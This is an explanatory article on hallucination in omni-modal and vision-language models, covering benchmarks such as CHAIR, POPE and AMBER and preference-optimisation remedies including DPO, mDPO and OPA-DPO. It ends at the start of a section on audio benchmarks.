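# Hallucination in omni-modal AI models and its reduction by preference optimisation

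## Omni-modal models, hallucination and preference optimisation

An omni-modal model is a language model that takes in text, images or video, and sound together, and answers in text, sometimes also in speech or images. Each kind of input or output is called a modality. Such models often produce hallucinations, which are statements that their inputs do not support, such as a mention of a sound that is not in the recording or an object that is not in the picture. One remedy, preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of alternatives, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

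### How an omni-modal model takes in sight and sound

A language model first splits text into tokens, each about as long as a short word or a syllable, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Images and sound can therefore be added to the same sequence if other networks turn them into vectors of the right length. In an omni-modal model, a vision encoder produces vectors for patches of the image, and an audio encoder produces vectors for slices of the recording. Small projection layers convert both to the language model's format. The language model then processes the whole sequence and predicts the answer one token at a time.

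Most research on the subject uses Qwen2.5-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its example. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how it processes sound and images. The model converts sound into a spectrogram, which records the strength of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An encoder that starts from the weights of the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 turns the spectrogram into vectors that each cover about 40 milliseconds, so a second of sound takes up about 25 tokens. Another encoder, with about 675 million parameters, divides each image or video frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a small network then merges the vectors from every two-by-two block of patches into one. An image of 448 by 448 pixels therefore has 1,024 patches and takes up 256 tokens.

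The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes how a small open model of similar design connects an encoder to the language model. The prompt contains a run of placeholder tokens where the image or recording belongs, and the encoder's projected vectors replace them.

To order the tokens of a video with sound, Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the clip into two-second chunks, puts each chunk's visual tokens before its audio tokens, and encodes the time of each token in steps of 40 milliseconds. The attention mechanism, through which each token draws on the tokens before it, then freely combines visual and audio information. This lets the model match a voice to a face, but it also lets a visible dog raise the probability of the word "barking" even when the audio contains no bark.

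Alibaba calls the language model the Thinker. A second network, the Talker, turns the Thinker's text and internal vectors into speech. The two are easy to separate. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), for example, discards the Talker and builds a search system from the rest of the 3-billion-parameter version.

The Qwen Team trained the model in three stages. They first froze the language model and trained the projection layers, then the encoders, on images and recordings with matching text. Next they trained all the parameters on a further 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio and 100 billion of video with sound. The last stage added long sequences. Video with sound therefore supplied only about a twelfth of the image, video and audio tokens in the second stage, and in ordinary video the picture and sound mostly agree. Such data can teach a model to associate dogs with barking,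 but it presumably offers little practice with silent dogs.

Alibaba has since released three successors. Qwen3-Omni rebuilt both networks as mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with up to hundreds of billions of parameters. Each of its audio tokens covers 160 milliseconds, and it writes timestamps into the sequence as text. The newest, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, accepts a million tokens of context. In Alibaba's own comparison, it beat Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by more than 26% on average across 30 evaluations, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026). The higher-numbered Qwen4-35B-A3B is not part of this line. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token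 context* (2026) lists text, images and video as its inputs, but not sound.

Research on hallucination lags behind these releases. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (Mi, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) still tested Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6, another small open model. One likely reason is that such work needs access to a model's internals, which paid online services do not provide.

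### What counts as a hallucination

In writing about language models, "hallucination" refers to two kinds of error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with the input. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) makes the same distinction. Suppose a user photographs a poster that reads "Sydney, capital of Australia" and asks what it says. A model that answers "Sydney, capital of Australia" has described the input correctly, even though the statement is false. If it corrects the answer to "Canberra, capital of Australia", it has committed a faithfulness hallucination because the poster doesn't say that. Work on omni-modal models is mostly about conflict with the input, so "hallucination" has that sense from here on.

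In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define hallucination formally. Let G be the set of everything one can derive from the input. An output is hallucinated if at least one claim in it lies outside G, whether the input contradicts the claim or merely fails to support it. The claim may concern an object, an attribute such as colour or timbre, a relation, or an event.

This is a strict standard, and longer descriptions are more likely to fail it. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of descriptions with three claims would count as hallucinated, compared with 47% of those with six. The descriptions that Yang and colleagues collected contain an average of 5.6 claims for video and 3.5 for audio, so comparing whole descriptions would make video look worse even if the claims were equally accurate. That is a good reason to score each claim separately, as they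 do.

A claim made by an omni-modal model needs to be checked against the modality it describes. For example, barking from off screen supports the claim that a dog is nearby, but not the claim that a dog is visible. Much of the difficulty of studying and reducing hallucination in these models comes from this requirement.

### What misleads the model

One cause of hallucination is weak perception, in which the model fails to extract information that is present in the input. For example, it may mistake an oboe for a clarinet when nothing else in the input hints at an instrument. Another cause is the language prior, the model's expectation of an answer from the text alone. If a user sends a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and no mouse and asks what colour the mouse is, the model may answer "black" because that is a common answer to such questions. A third cause is interference from another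 modality. For example, the model may report hearing the ring of a hammer when a video shows a blacksmith at an anvil but its soundtrack contains only rain.

Real errors are harder to classify by cause. Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani (2026) give two examples in *MoD-DPO*. In the first, the soundtrack contains speech and the taps of a basketball, and the model answers yes to a question about a barking dog. They attribute this to false links between modalities. In the second, a silent clip shows a flooded street, and the model agrees that it saw water flowing in a river. They attribute this to the language prior, but a flooded street looks much like a river, so weak perception might explain the answer just as well.

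Removing an input helps to tell the causes apart. Mi and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered wrongly when given both picture and sound, withheld whichever of the two the question was not about, and asked again. They used two tests of cross-modal hallucination, CMM and AVHBench. Depending on the model and the direction of interference, between 52.9% and 74.4% of the wrong answers became right on CMM, and between 31.9% and 46.2% on AVHBench. In many cases, then, the model could extract the evidence, but the other modality interfered with its answer. The percentages probably overstate this effect somewhat, because when the only possible answers are yes and no, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, even if the change comes only from instability. On AVHBench, more than half of the errors remained after the competing input was removed, so interference alone cannot account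 for them.

Images seem more likely than sounds to interfere with how a model uses its other inputs. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten omni-modal models 1,000 combinations of a sentence, an image and a sound that each pointed to a different answer, and asked what the example was mainly about. Eight models followed the image more than half of the time, with Gemini 3 Flash doing so in 82% of cases. The other two, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, each followed the text in 52% of cases, consistent with earlier findings that text dominates in models without audio input. All ten followed the sound in less than 21% of cases, compared with the 33% expected if they had no preference. Because the question had no correct answer, the experiment shows which input influences a model most when inputs conflict, but not how often that influence leads to a false report.

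### Where the error appears

Most research concerns errors in text, such as mentioning the cries of gulls when describing a quiet beach. A model that speaks can also introduce errors in its speech, for example by saying "sixteen fifteen" when its written answer correctly gives the departure time as 16:50. When a model generates an image, the input it can contradict is the user's request, as when it adds a basket to a bicycle that the user wanted without one.

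Yang and colleagues found hallucinations in 48.1% of their samples of generated images, video and audio, and in 39.2% of their samples of text about such media. These rates are weak evidence of how often models hallucinate in everyday use, because the researchers chose the benchmark's samples deliberately and dropped about a quarter of the candidates when annotators disagreed.

The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* traces "hallucinations" in the speech produced by the model's Talker to wrong labels and mispronunciations in the training data. The report on its successor also lists skipped words and badly rendered numbers. To reduce these errors, the Qwen Team ranked speech samples of the same text by their rates of wrong words and misplaced pauses, then used direct preference optimisation to train the Talker to favour the good samples over the bad. On the hardest of three test sets, the share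 of wrong words fell from 7.97% to 6.54%. Direct preference optimisation is also the starting point for nearly all the training against hallucination in text.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older procedure first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each pair consists of an input $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For an omni-modal model, $x$ includes the question, the images and the audio.

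The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a judge prefers one answer to another with a probability that depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

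Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

The next ingredient is the goal of training. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. The goal is a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

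$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β controls how strongly that distance is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is unreliable for that answer.

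This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But one can solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

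Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same input, so the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is the probability of the observed preference in terms of the language model alone, and the loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

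Here $h(y)$, the log-ratio of an answer $y$, is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that, with β = 0.1, training raises the log-ratio of the chosen answer to 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer to −1. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss falls to about 0.55.

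β also determines how far the model must move before the loss is satisfied. For the formula to assign a 90% probability to the recorded preference, the two log-ratios must differ by about 22 when β is 0.1, and by only 4.4 when β is 0.5. A larger β thus keeps the model closer to its starting point. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

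The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If they were −3 and −6 instead of +2 and −1, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss 0.55, but the chosen answer would have about a twentieth of its original probability and the rejected one about a four-hundredth. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, which may also contain hallucinations. Chaubey and colleagues mention a later variant, mDPO, that adds a term to stop the probability of correct answers from falling in this way.

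The loss has another gap, which matters more for hallucination. Suppose the chosen answer is "No, there is no siren" and the rejected one is "Yes, a siren is wailing". The model can lower the loss by making better use of the soundtrack, or by becoming more likely to deny sirens regardless of the soundtrack. This gap follows from the formula. Chaubey and colleagues observe that ordinary DPO often allows such shortcuts, and in both of their printed examples, the barking dog and the river, the model still answered yes after DPO training. These examples are weak evidence, since they were chosen to promote a rival method. Later datasets include input pairs meant to close the gap, which keep the answer but corrupt or swap the picture or the sound. Because the inputs in each pair differ, the terms with $Z(x)$ no longer cancel, and the derivation above does not cover these pairs without further assumptions.

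## Hallucination about images and the first preference datasets

Researchers studied hallucination about still images before sound, and many of the tests and losses now used for omni-modal models come from that earlier work. Most of the scores in this section are for models released between 2018 and 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. The scores are useful for comparing methods but are a poor guide to how often models err today.

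### Counting objects that are not in the picture

In 2018, captioning models wrote one short sentence about a picture, and researchers usually scored it by its overlap with human-written captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) showed that such scores can miss invented objects. One model described a photograph as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". There was no bench, but the caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common overlap measure, while another model's caption that left out the bench scored 0.54.

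Their own measure, CHAIR, compares the objects in a caption with those in the picture. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), one of which is hallucinated, so its CHAIR_i is one third. Its CHAIR_s is 1 because it is a single caption and contains an error.

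CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a collection of photographs. It uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to "person", and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because the labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions leave out many things they can see.

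Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model. Nearly all models invented dining tables most often. To look for causes, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the wrong words with the predictions of two other models, one given only the image and one given only the preceding words. After "A plate of food with broccoli and a", for instance, the text-only model ranked "fork" first, and the captioning model wrote "fork" although the picture had none. The captioning models that invented more objects tended to make errors of this kind, which suggests that the language prior is a cause.

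They also found that training for a higher CIDEr score could make hallucination worse. One model's score rose from 107.6 to 117.2 with this training, but the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

### Yes-or-no questions and yes bias

By 2023, chat models could describe a picture at any length, which made CHAIR less reliable. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early open chat model for images, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The descriptions were longer, and 62.7% of them included an invented object, compared with 32.7% of the captions.

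POPE is a test made up of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". It has six questions for each of 500 images, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. The questions with the answer no are about absent objects, which the test's three versions choose in different ways. In order of increasing difficulty, the random version picks any absent object, the popular version picks absent objects that are common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version picks absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. For example, the adversarial version might include a question about a fork for a photograph of a table with plates but no fork.

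POPE exposed a strong bias towards answering yes. On the adversarial version, LLaVA answered yes 99.1% of the time. It was right on 99.9% of the questions whose correct answer was yes, but its overall accuracy of 50.8% implies that it was right on only 1.7% of those whose correct answer was no. Later work calls these two shares perception accuracy and hallucination resistance. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, had a perception accuracy of about 93% on both the random and adversarial versions, but its hallucination resistance fell from about 84% on the random version to 55% on the adversarial one.

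Li and colleagues ranked the models mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with perception accuracy. F1 hides yes bias, because a model that always answers yes still scores 66.7%, from a precision of 50% and a perception accuracy of 100%. This also weakens one argument for POPE, which is Li and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across four wordings of the question, ranging from 66.7% to 68.7%. Those values are close to the score for always answering yes, so the stability may come from LLaVA's bias rather than from the test.

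A comparison with the models' captions gives better evidence for POPE. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects, and its captions mentioned none of them. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445 objects, and its captions mentioned five of them.

### Attributes, relations and counts

An answer about an image can be wrong even if every object it names is present. Suppose a photograph shows two brown dogs under a table. Mentioning a cat would be an object error, calling the dogs black would be an attribute error, saying they are on the table would be a relation error, and saying there are three dogs would be a counting error.

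In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct a model's answers and sorted the corrections by type. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous. A test of objects alone would therefore have missed more than half of the errors.

Later tests cover more types of hallucination. *H-POPE* (2024) extended yes-or-no questions to attributes. AMBER, a test with about 1,000 images, measures how many descriptions contain a hallucination and how many of the real objects they cover. It also includes yes-or-no questions about several types of error. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. The model answered 87.4% correctly on whether an object exists,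 80.7% on number and 77.7% on attributes, but only 58.5% on relations.

MMHal-Bench uses open questions instead. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, wrote 96 of them in eight categories. Some have a false premise, such as asking the gender of a motorcycle's rider when nobody is riding it. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using a list of the objects in the image and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues nevertheless judged GPT-4 unreliable for detecting hallucinations because the object lists are incomplete, so they used human judges.

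### How the first preference pairs were made

For LLaVA-RLHF, the earliest of the datasets, Sun and colleagues sampled two answers to the same question from a LLaVA model and asked crowdworkers which contained fewer hallucinations. They collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000. They then used the older procedure, with a separate reward model, instead of DPO.

At first this did little to reduce hallucination. The reward model had started from a LLaVA model and sometimes failed to detect invented details, so the chat model could get a high reward by giving longer answers. The chat model's score on a general test of answer quality rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model human captions of each image and penalised long answers, which raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1.

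Yu and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to rank two long answers that contain different mistakes, and that a ranking does not show which words were wrong. For their dataset, RLHF-V, annotators instead rewrote only the false segments of each answer. The 1,400 corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. The training loss, a variant of DPO, gives each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 10 corrected ones, the corrections would carry 45% of the weight instead of the 14% they would have under equal weighting.

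The share of answers with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5% when people graded answers to 146 questions. Half of that improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers to questions about images, which alone lowered the rate to 65.1%. The extra weight on corrections made little difference, since plain DPO on the same data gave 57.5%, only three more answers with hallucinations.

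Human corrections are expensive, so other groups used models to write or judge the answers. For POVID, introduced in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), GPT-4V inserted plausible errors into correct answers. For HA-DPO, introduced in *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), GPT-4 corrected errors in the model's own answers. The paper stresses that the chosen and rejected answers should have the same style, because otherwise a model could learn to write like GPT-4 without becoming more accurate. *RLAIF-V* (2024) took both answers from the model being trained and used an open model to judge which contained fewer false claims.

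Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) retested several of the resulting models in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. The table shows the share of detailed descriptions that contained an invented object on Object HalBench, a test based on CHAIR. The first two rows are results from Yu and colleagues, and the other three are Yang and colleagues' retests of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Size | Before | After |
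|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | Model's answer that people preferred | Model's other answer | 10,000 | 63.0% | 38.1% |
| RLHF-V | Model's answer with human corrections | Same answer, uncorrected | 1,400 | 50.5% | 12.2% |
| POVID | Correct reference answer | Same answer with errors from GPT-4V | 17,000 | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| HA-DPO | Model's answer with corrections from GPT-4 | Same answer, uncorrected | 6,000 | 55.7% | 54.0% |
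| RLAIF-V | Model's answer with fewer errors, according to an open model | Model's other answer | 16,000 | 55.7% | 16.0% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. LLaVA-RLHF, for example, also had a newer language model and a larger amount of ordinary training data than the LLaVA in its "before" column. Results vary even for the same method. Yang and colleagues measured 54.0% for HA-DPO, while another published comparison gives 39.9%. Still, the gap between RLAIF-V and the two datasets above it is too large to dismiss, and the number of pairs does not explain it. Researchers looked for the explanation in the loss and the origin of the answers.

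### Preference training that ignores the image

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO uses the image. They trained Bunny, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 answer pairs about images, once with ordinary DPO and once with every image removed, so that the model had only the question and the two answers. The model trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

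So whatever the model learned from DPO, it could have learned from text alone. The answers came from a dataset built with 12 different models, and better models may well write in a recognisable way. Chosen answers might also be more cautious than rejected ones, or differ in length. A model that learns these patterns can lower the DPO loss without using the images.

The check used only one small model and a test of 96 questions. Ordinary DPO had improved the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to explain. The check shows that the images added little in this case, but they may add more in others.

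The remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. Let $m$ be the intact image, $m'$ a corrupted version of it, and $h(y \mid m)$ the log-ratio of answer $y$ when the model sees image $m$. The question stays the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out. The first term is ordinary DPO on an answer pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w \mid m) - h(y_l \mid m)]\big).$$

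The second uses an input pair, which keeps the chosen answer and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{input}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w \mid m) - h(y_w \mid m')]\big).$$

The third is an anchor, which pushes up the probability of the chosen answer itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w \mid m) - \delta\big).$$

The full loss is the sum of the three terms, with δ normally set to zero. Plain DPO scored log-ratios of +2 and −1 the same as log-ratios of −3 and −6. With β = 0.1, the anchor term is 0.60 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second, so the full loss is lower for the first.

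To see what the input pair adds, suppose a photograph shows a red bus and the question is what colour the bus is. The chosen answer is "red", the rejected answer is "yellow", and no other answers are possible. The corrupted image is a crop that shows only sky. Before training, the model gives "red" a probability of 0.4 for either image. The table compares two ways the model might change, again with β = 0.1.

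| Model | P("red"), intact | P("red"), crop | Answer-pair loss | Input-pair loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Ignores the image | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.608 | 0.693 | 0.659 |
| Uses the image | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.608 | 0.659 | 0.659 |

The model that ignores the image has doubled the probability of "red" and cut that of "yellow" to a third. The log-ratios are log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log ⅓ ≈ −1.10, so the margin is 0.1 × 1.79 = 0.179 and the answer-pair loss falls to 0.608. The model that uses the image has exactly the same answer-pair loss, and the anchor is also the same for both models. But the probability of "red" has doubled for the crop too, so the two log-ratios in the input pair cancel and that loss stays at log 2. It can fall only if the answer's probability, relative to its starting value, becomes higher for the intact image than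 for the crop.

The new terms substantially reduced hallucination in Bunny. The share of its descriptions with an invented object was 43.0% before training, 44.3% after ordinary DPO and 27.0% after mDPO. When Wang and colleagues removed the input-pair term from mDPO, the share rose to 40.3%, and when they removed the anchor instead, it rose to 34.3%. On MMHal-Bench questions with a false premise, the score was 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO, although each category has only about a dozen questions. However, mDPO also made Bunny's descriptions less complete. On AMBER, they covered 67.4% of the real objects, compared with 75.6% before training.

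### Choosing the corrupted input

The result depends on which corrupted image is used. Wang and colleagues got their best result, the 27.0% above, with a random crop of less than a fifth of the picture. Larger crops gave 33.7%, and an unrelated photograph gave 40.7%. The unrelated photograph is probably too easy to tell from the original, so the model can lower the loss without attending to detail.

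Small crops may also create a shortcut. A model could learn to be less confident in any answer when the image is an enlarged crop, without using the image to check the colour of the bus. Neither this experiment nor the loss rules that out.

The opposite problem occurs when the corrupted input in a pair still supports the answer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in video in *PaMi-VDPO*. Playing a clip backwards makes "the man walks to the left" false, but "the cup is on the table" stays true. Using the reversed clip as the rejected input for the second statement teaches the model to doubt a correct answer. Ding and colleagues call such clips false-rejected.

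To measure the effect, they trained one model on 3,000 questions that depended on the order of events and another on 3,000 random questions. Both models were trained with shuffled frames as the corrupted input. The first model hallucinated less and kept its general abilities, while the second did worse on general tests.

Their solution is to make several altered versions of each clip and give the most weight to the one that changes the model's output the most. This improved their base model by 5.3% on a test of video hallucination. A possible weakness is that if the model ignores a relevant change in the clip, its output will barely change, so the method will give little weight to the example the model most needs to learn from.

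Despite these difficulties, researchers have applied mDPO to audio, and OmniDPO uses input pairs for both the picture and the sound of a video. Visual contrastive decoding also compares intact and damaged images, but it does so while the model is answering and requires no training.

### Answers that the model would never give

Yang and colleagues looked for the explanation in the training answers instead of the loss. They argue that DPO learns little from a chosen answer that the model would almost never produce. They call an answer on-policy if its probability under the reference model is above some small threshold, and off-policy otherwise. Corrections from people or GPT-4V are often off-policy. Both answers in each RLAIF-V pair are on-policy because the model wrote them, and Yang and colleagues credit RLAIF-V's success to this.

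Their first argument concerns the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence contains the term

$$\pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. They conclude that the model can never learn a strictly off-policy answer.

That conclusion holds only in the limit. A language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Under DPO's exact solution with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 7 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by $e^{70}$, or about $10^{30}$. Almost any long answer is also improbable as a whole. If each of 80 tokens has a probability of one half, the answer has a probability of about $10^{-24}$, even if the model generated it. It makes more sense to compare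 average probabilities per token, as Yang and colleagues do in their experiments.

Their second argument is more convincing. The DPO loss measures how much training has changed the two probabilities, so it can be low even when the rejected answer is still more likely. Suppose the log-probability of the rejected answer is −40 and that of the chosen answer is −80. Training raises the chosen answer to −50 and leaves the rejected one unchanged. With β = 0.1, the margin is now 3, and the weight of this pair in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. The pair now has little effect on training, although the chosen answer is still about 22,000 times less likely than the rejected one.

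To get around this, Yang and colleagues made the corrections on-policy before starting DPO. Their method, OPA-DPO, has four steps:

1. The model answers questions about images.
2. GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model the corrected answers, along with reference answers to the same questions.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model, and DPO begins, with input pairs and anchors like those of mDPO.

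They tested the idea with 4,800 examples and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without the third step, DPO barely changed the average probability of the corrected answers. With it, the probability rose clearly. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination tells a more complicated story:

| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% |
| DPO only | 22.6% |
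| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% |

DPO on the off-policy corrections removed about a third of the hallucinations. It may have worked mainly by making the rejected answers less likely, since those came from the model itself. The best model also had more training than the DPO-only model, including two extra passes over the good answers. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning first helps, but it does not prove that on-policy answers are the reason.

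The trained model had also become more cautious. On the adversarial version of POPE, its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Because half of the correct answers are yes, its hallucination resistance must have risen from about 90% to 97%, while its perception accuracy fell from about 80% to 68%. After preference training, it therefore missed almost a third of the objects that were present in the images. Its predecessor LLaVA had the opposite problem two years earlier, in 2023, when it said yes to nearly everything.

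### Self-corrected answers

If a stronger model's corrections are too unlike a model's own writing, the model can write the corrections itself. Lim and colleagues first measured the difference on 200 LLaVA-1.5-7B descriptions that contained hallucinations, comparing the average log-probability per token of each description with that of its correction. GPT-4V's corrections were much less probable than the originals, while those LLaVA wrote after being told what was wrong were about as probable.

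AVES-DPO builds preference pairs from LLaVA's corrections of its own descriptions. It breaks a description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors then look for each object, and if they disagree, two larger vision-language models decide. The same two models check the attributes and relations. A claim counts as true or false only if both checkers agree. LLaVA then rewrites its description without the errors and adds details it had missed. The new version goes through the same checks, and if it fails, LLaVA tries again, up to three times for the 7-billion-parameter model. The final version becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

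Lim and colleagues label this feedback "Self", which is only partly right. LLaVA writes the feedback, but the information about what is wrong comes from other models, including two with 30 billion parameters or more. The method doesn't need a paid model such as GPT-4V, but it still needs a better judge than the model being trained.

Plain DPO on 5,200 pairs cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2%. Accuracy on relations, the weakest type, rose from 58.5% to 66.6%, whereas SENTINEL, another recent method that uses the model's own answers, lowered it to 48.7%. The gains did not fully carry over to the 13-billion-parameter model, whose hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 54% to 58%.

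Lim and colleagues also say that they used about 1/25 as much data as LLaVA-RLHF, for which they list 122,000 examples. That figure matches the number of ordinary training examples that Sun and colleagues added before they collected any preferences. Sun and colleagues then collected 10,000 human comparisons, and AVES-DPO used about half that many pairs.

Here too, the model's descriptions covered fewer of the objects actually in the images. Coverage on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, even though the method has a step for adding missing details. Some of the drop in hallucination therefore probably comes from the model describing less.

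## Hallucination about sound and speech

An audio-language model takes in text and sound but no images. It is designed like an omni-modal model without the vision encoder, and researchers often test Qwen2.5-Omni alongside such models by giving it only sound. Without images, errors about sound come mainly from weak perception, the language prior, or misleading words in the question or the recording.

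### Types of error

The most obvious error is reporting a sound that never occurred. *AHa-Bench* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) collects about 1,000 questions that tend to provoke errors about sound, and its website shows answers from three models. In one example, Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, reported a cat's meow in a recording that seems to contain a growling dog and no cat.

Models can also misjudge the order, number, duration or source of sounds that are present. In one clip, Qwen2-Audio placed a gunshot after a person's words when it came before them. In another, it described real barking as a human imitation.

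Models can also rely on the words spoken instead of the sound. In one clip, what seems to be a child's voice says "I am a very old person". Asked whether the speaker is a child, judging by the timbre, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the high pitch but answered no because of what the speaker had said. In another clip, someone says the dog is barking again, and Gemini counted the remark as barking.

Speech recognisers have a related fault of producing words that nobody spoke, which Koenecke and colleagues documented for Whisper in 2024. *AHA* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites that work among the evidence that silence can trigger repeating text.

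Audio-language models make the same mistake. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played several models a recording with no intelligible speech and asked what the speaker said. MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal answered "and subscribe for more videos!". Online videos often end with phrases like these, so the training data presumably contained many of them. GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about the rising cost of university tuition.

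### AHa-Bench and HalluAudio

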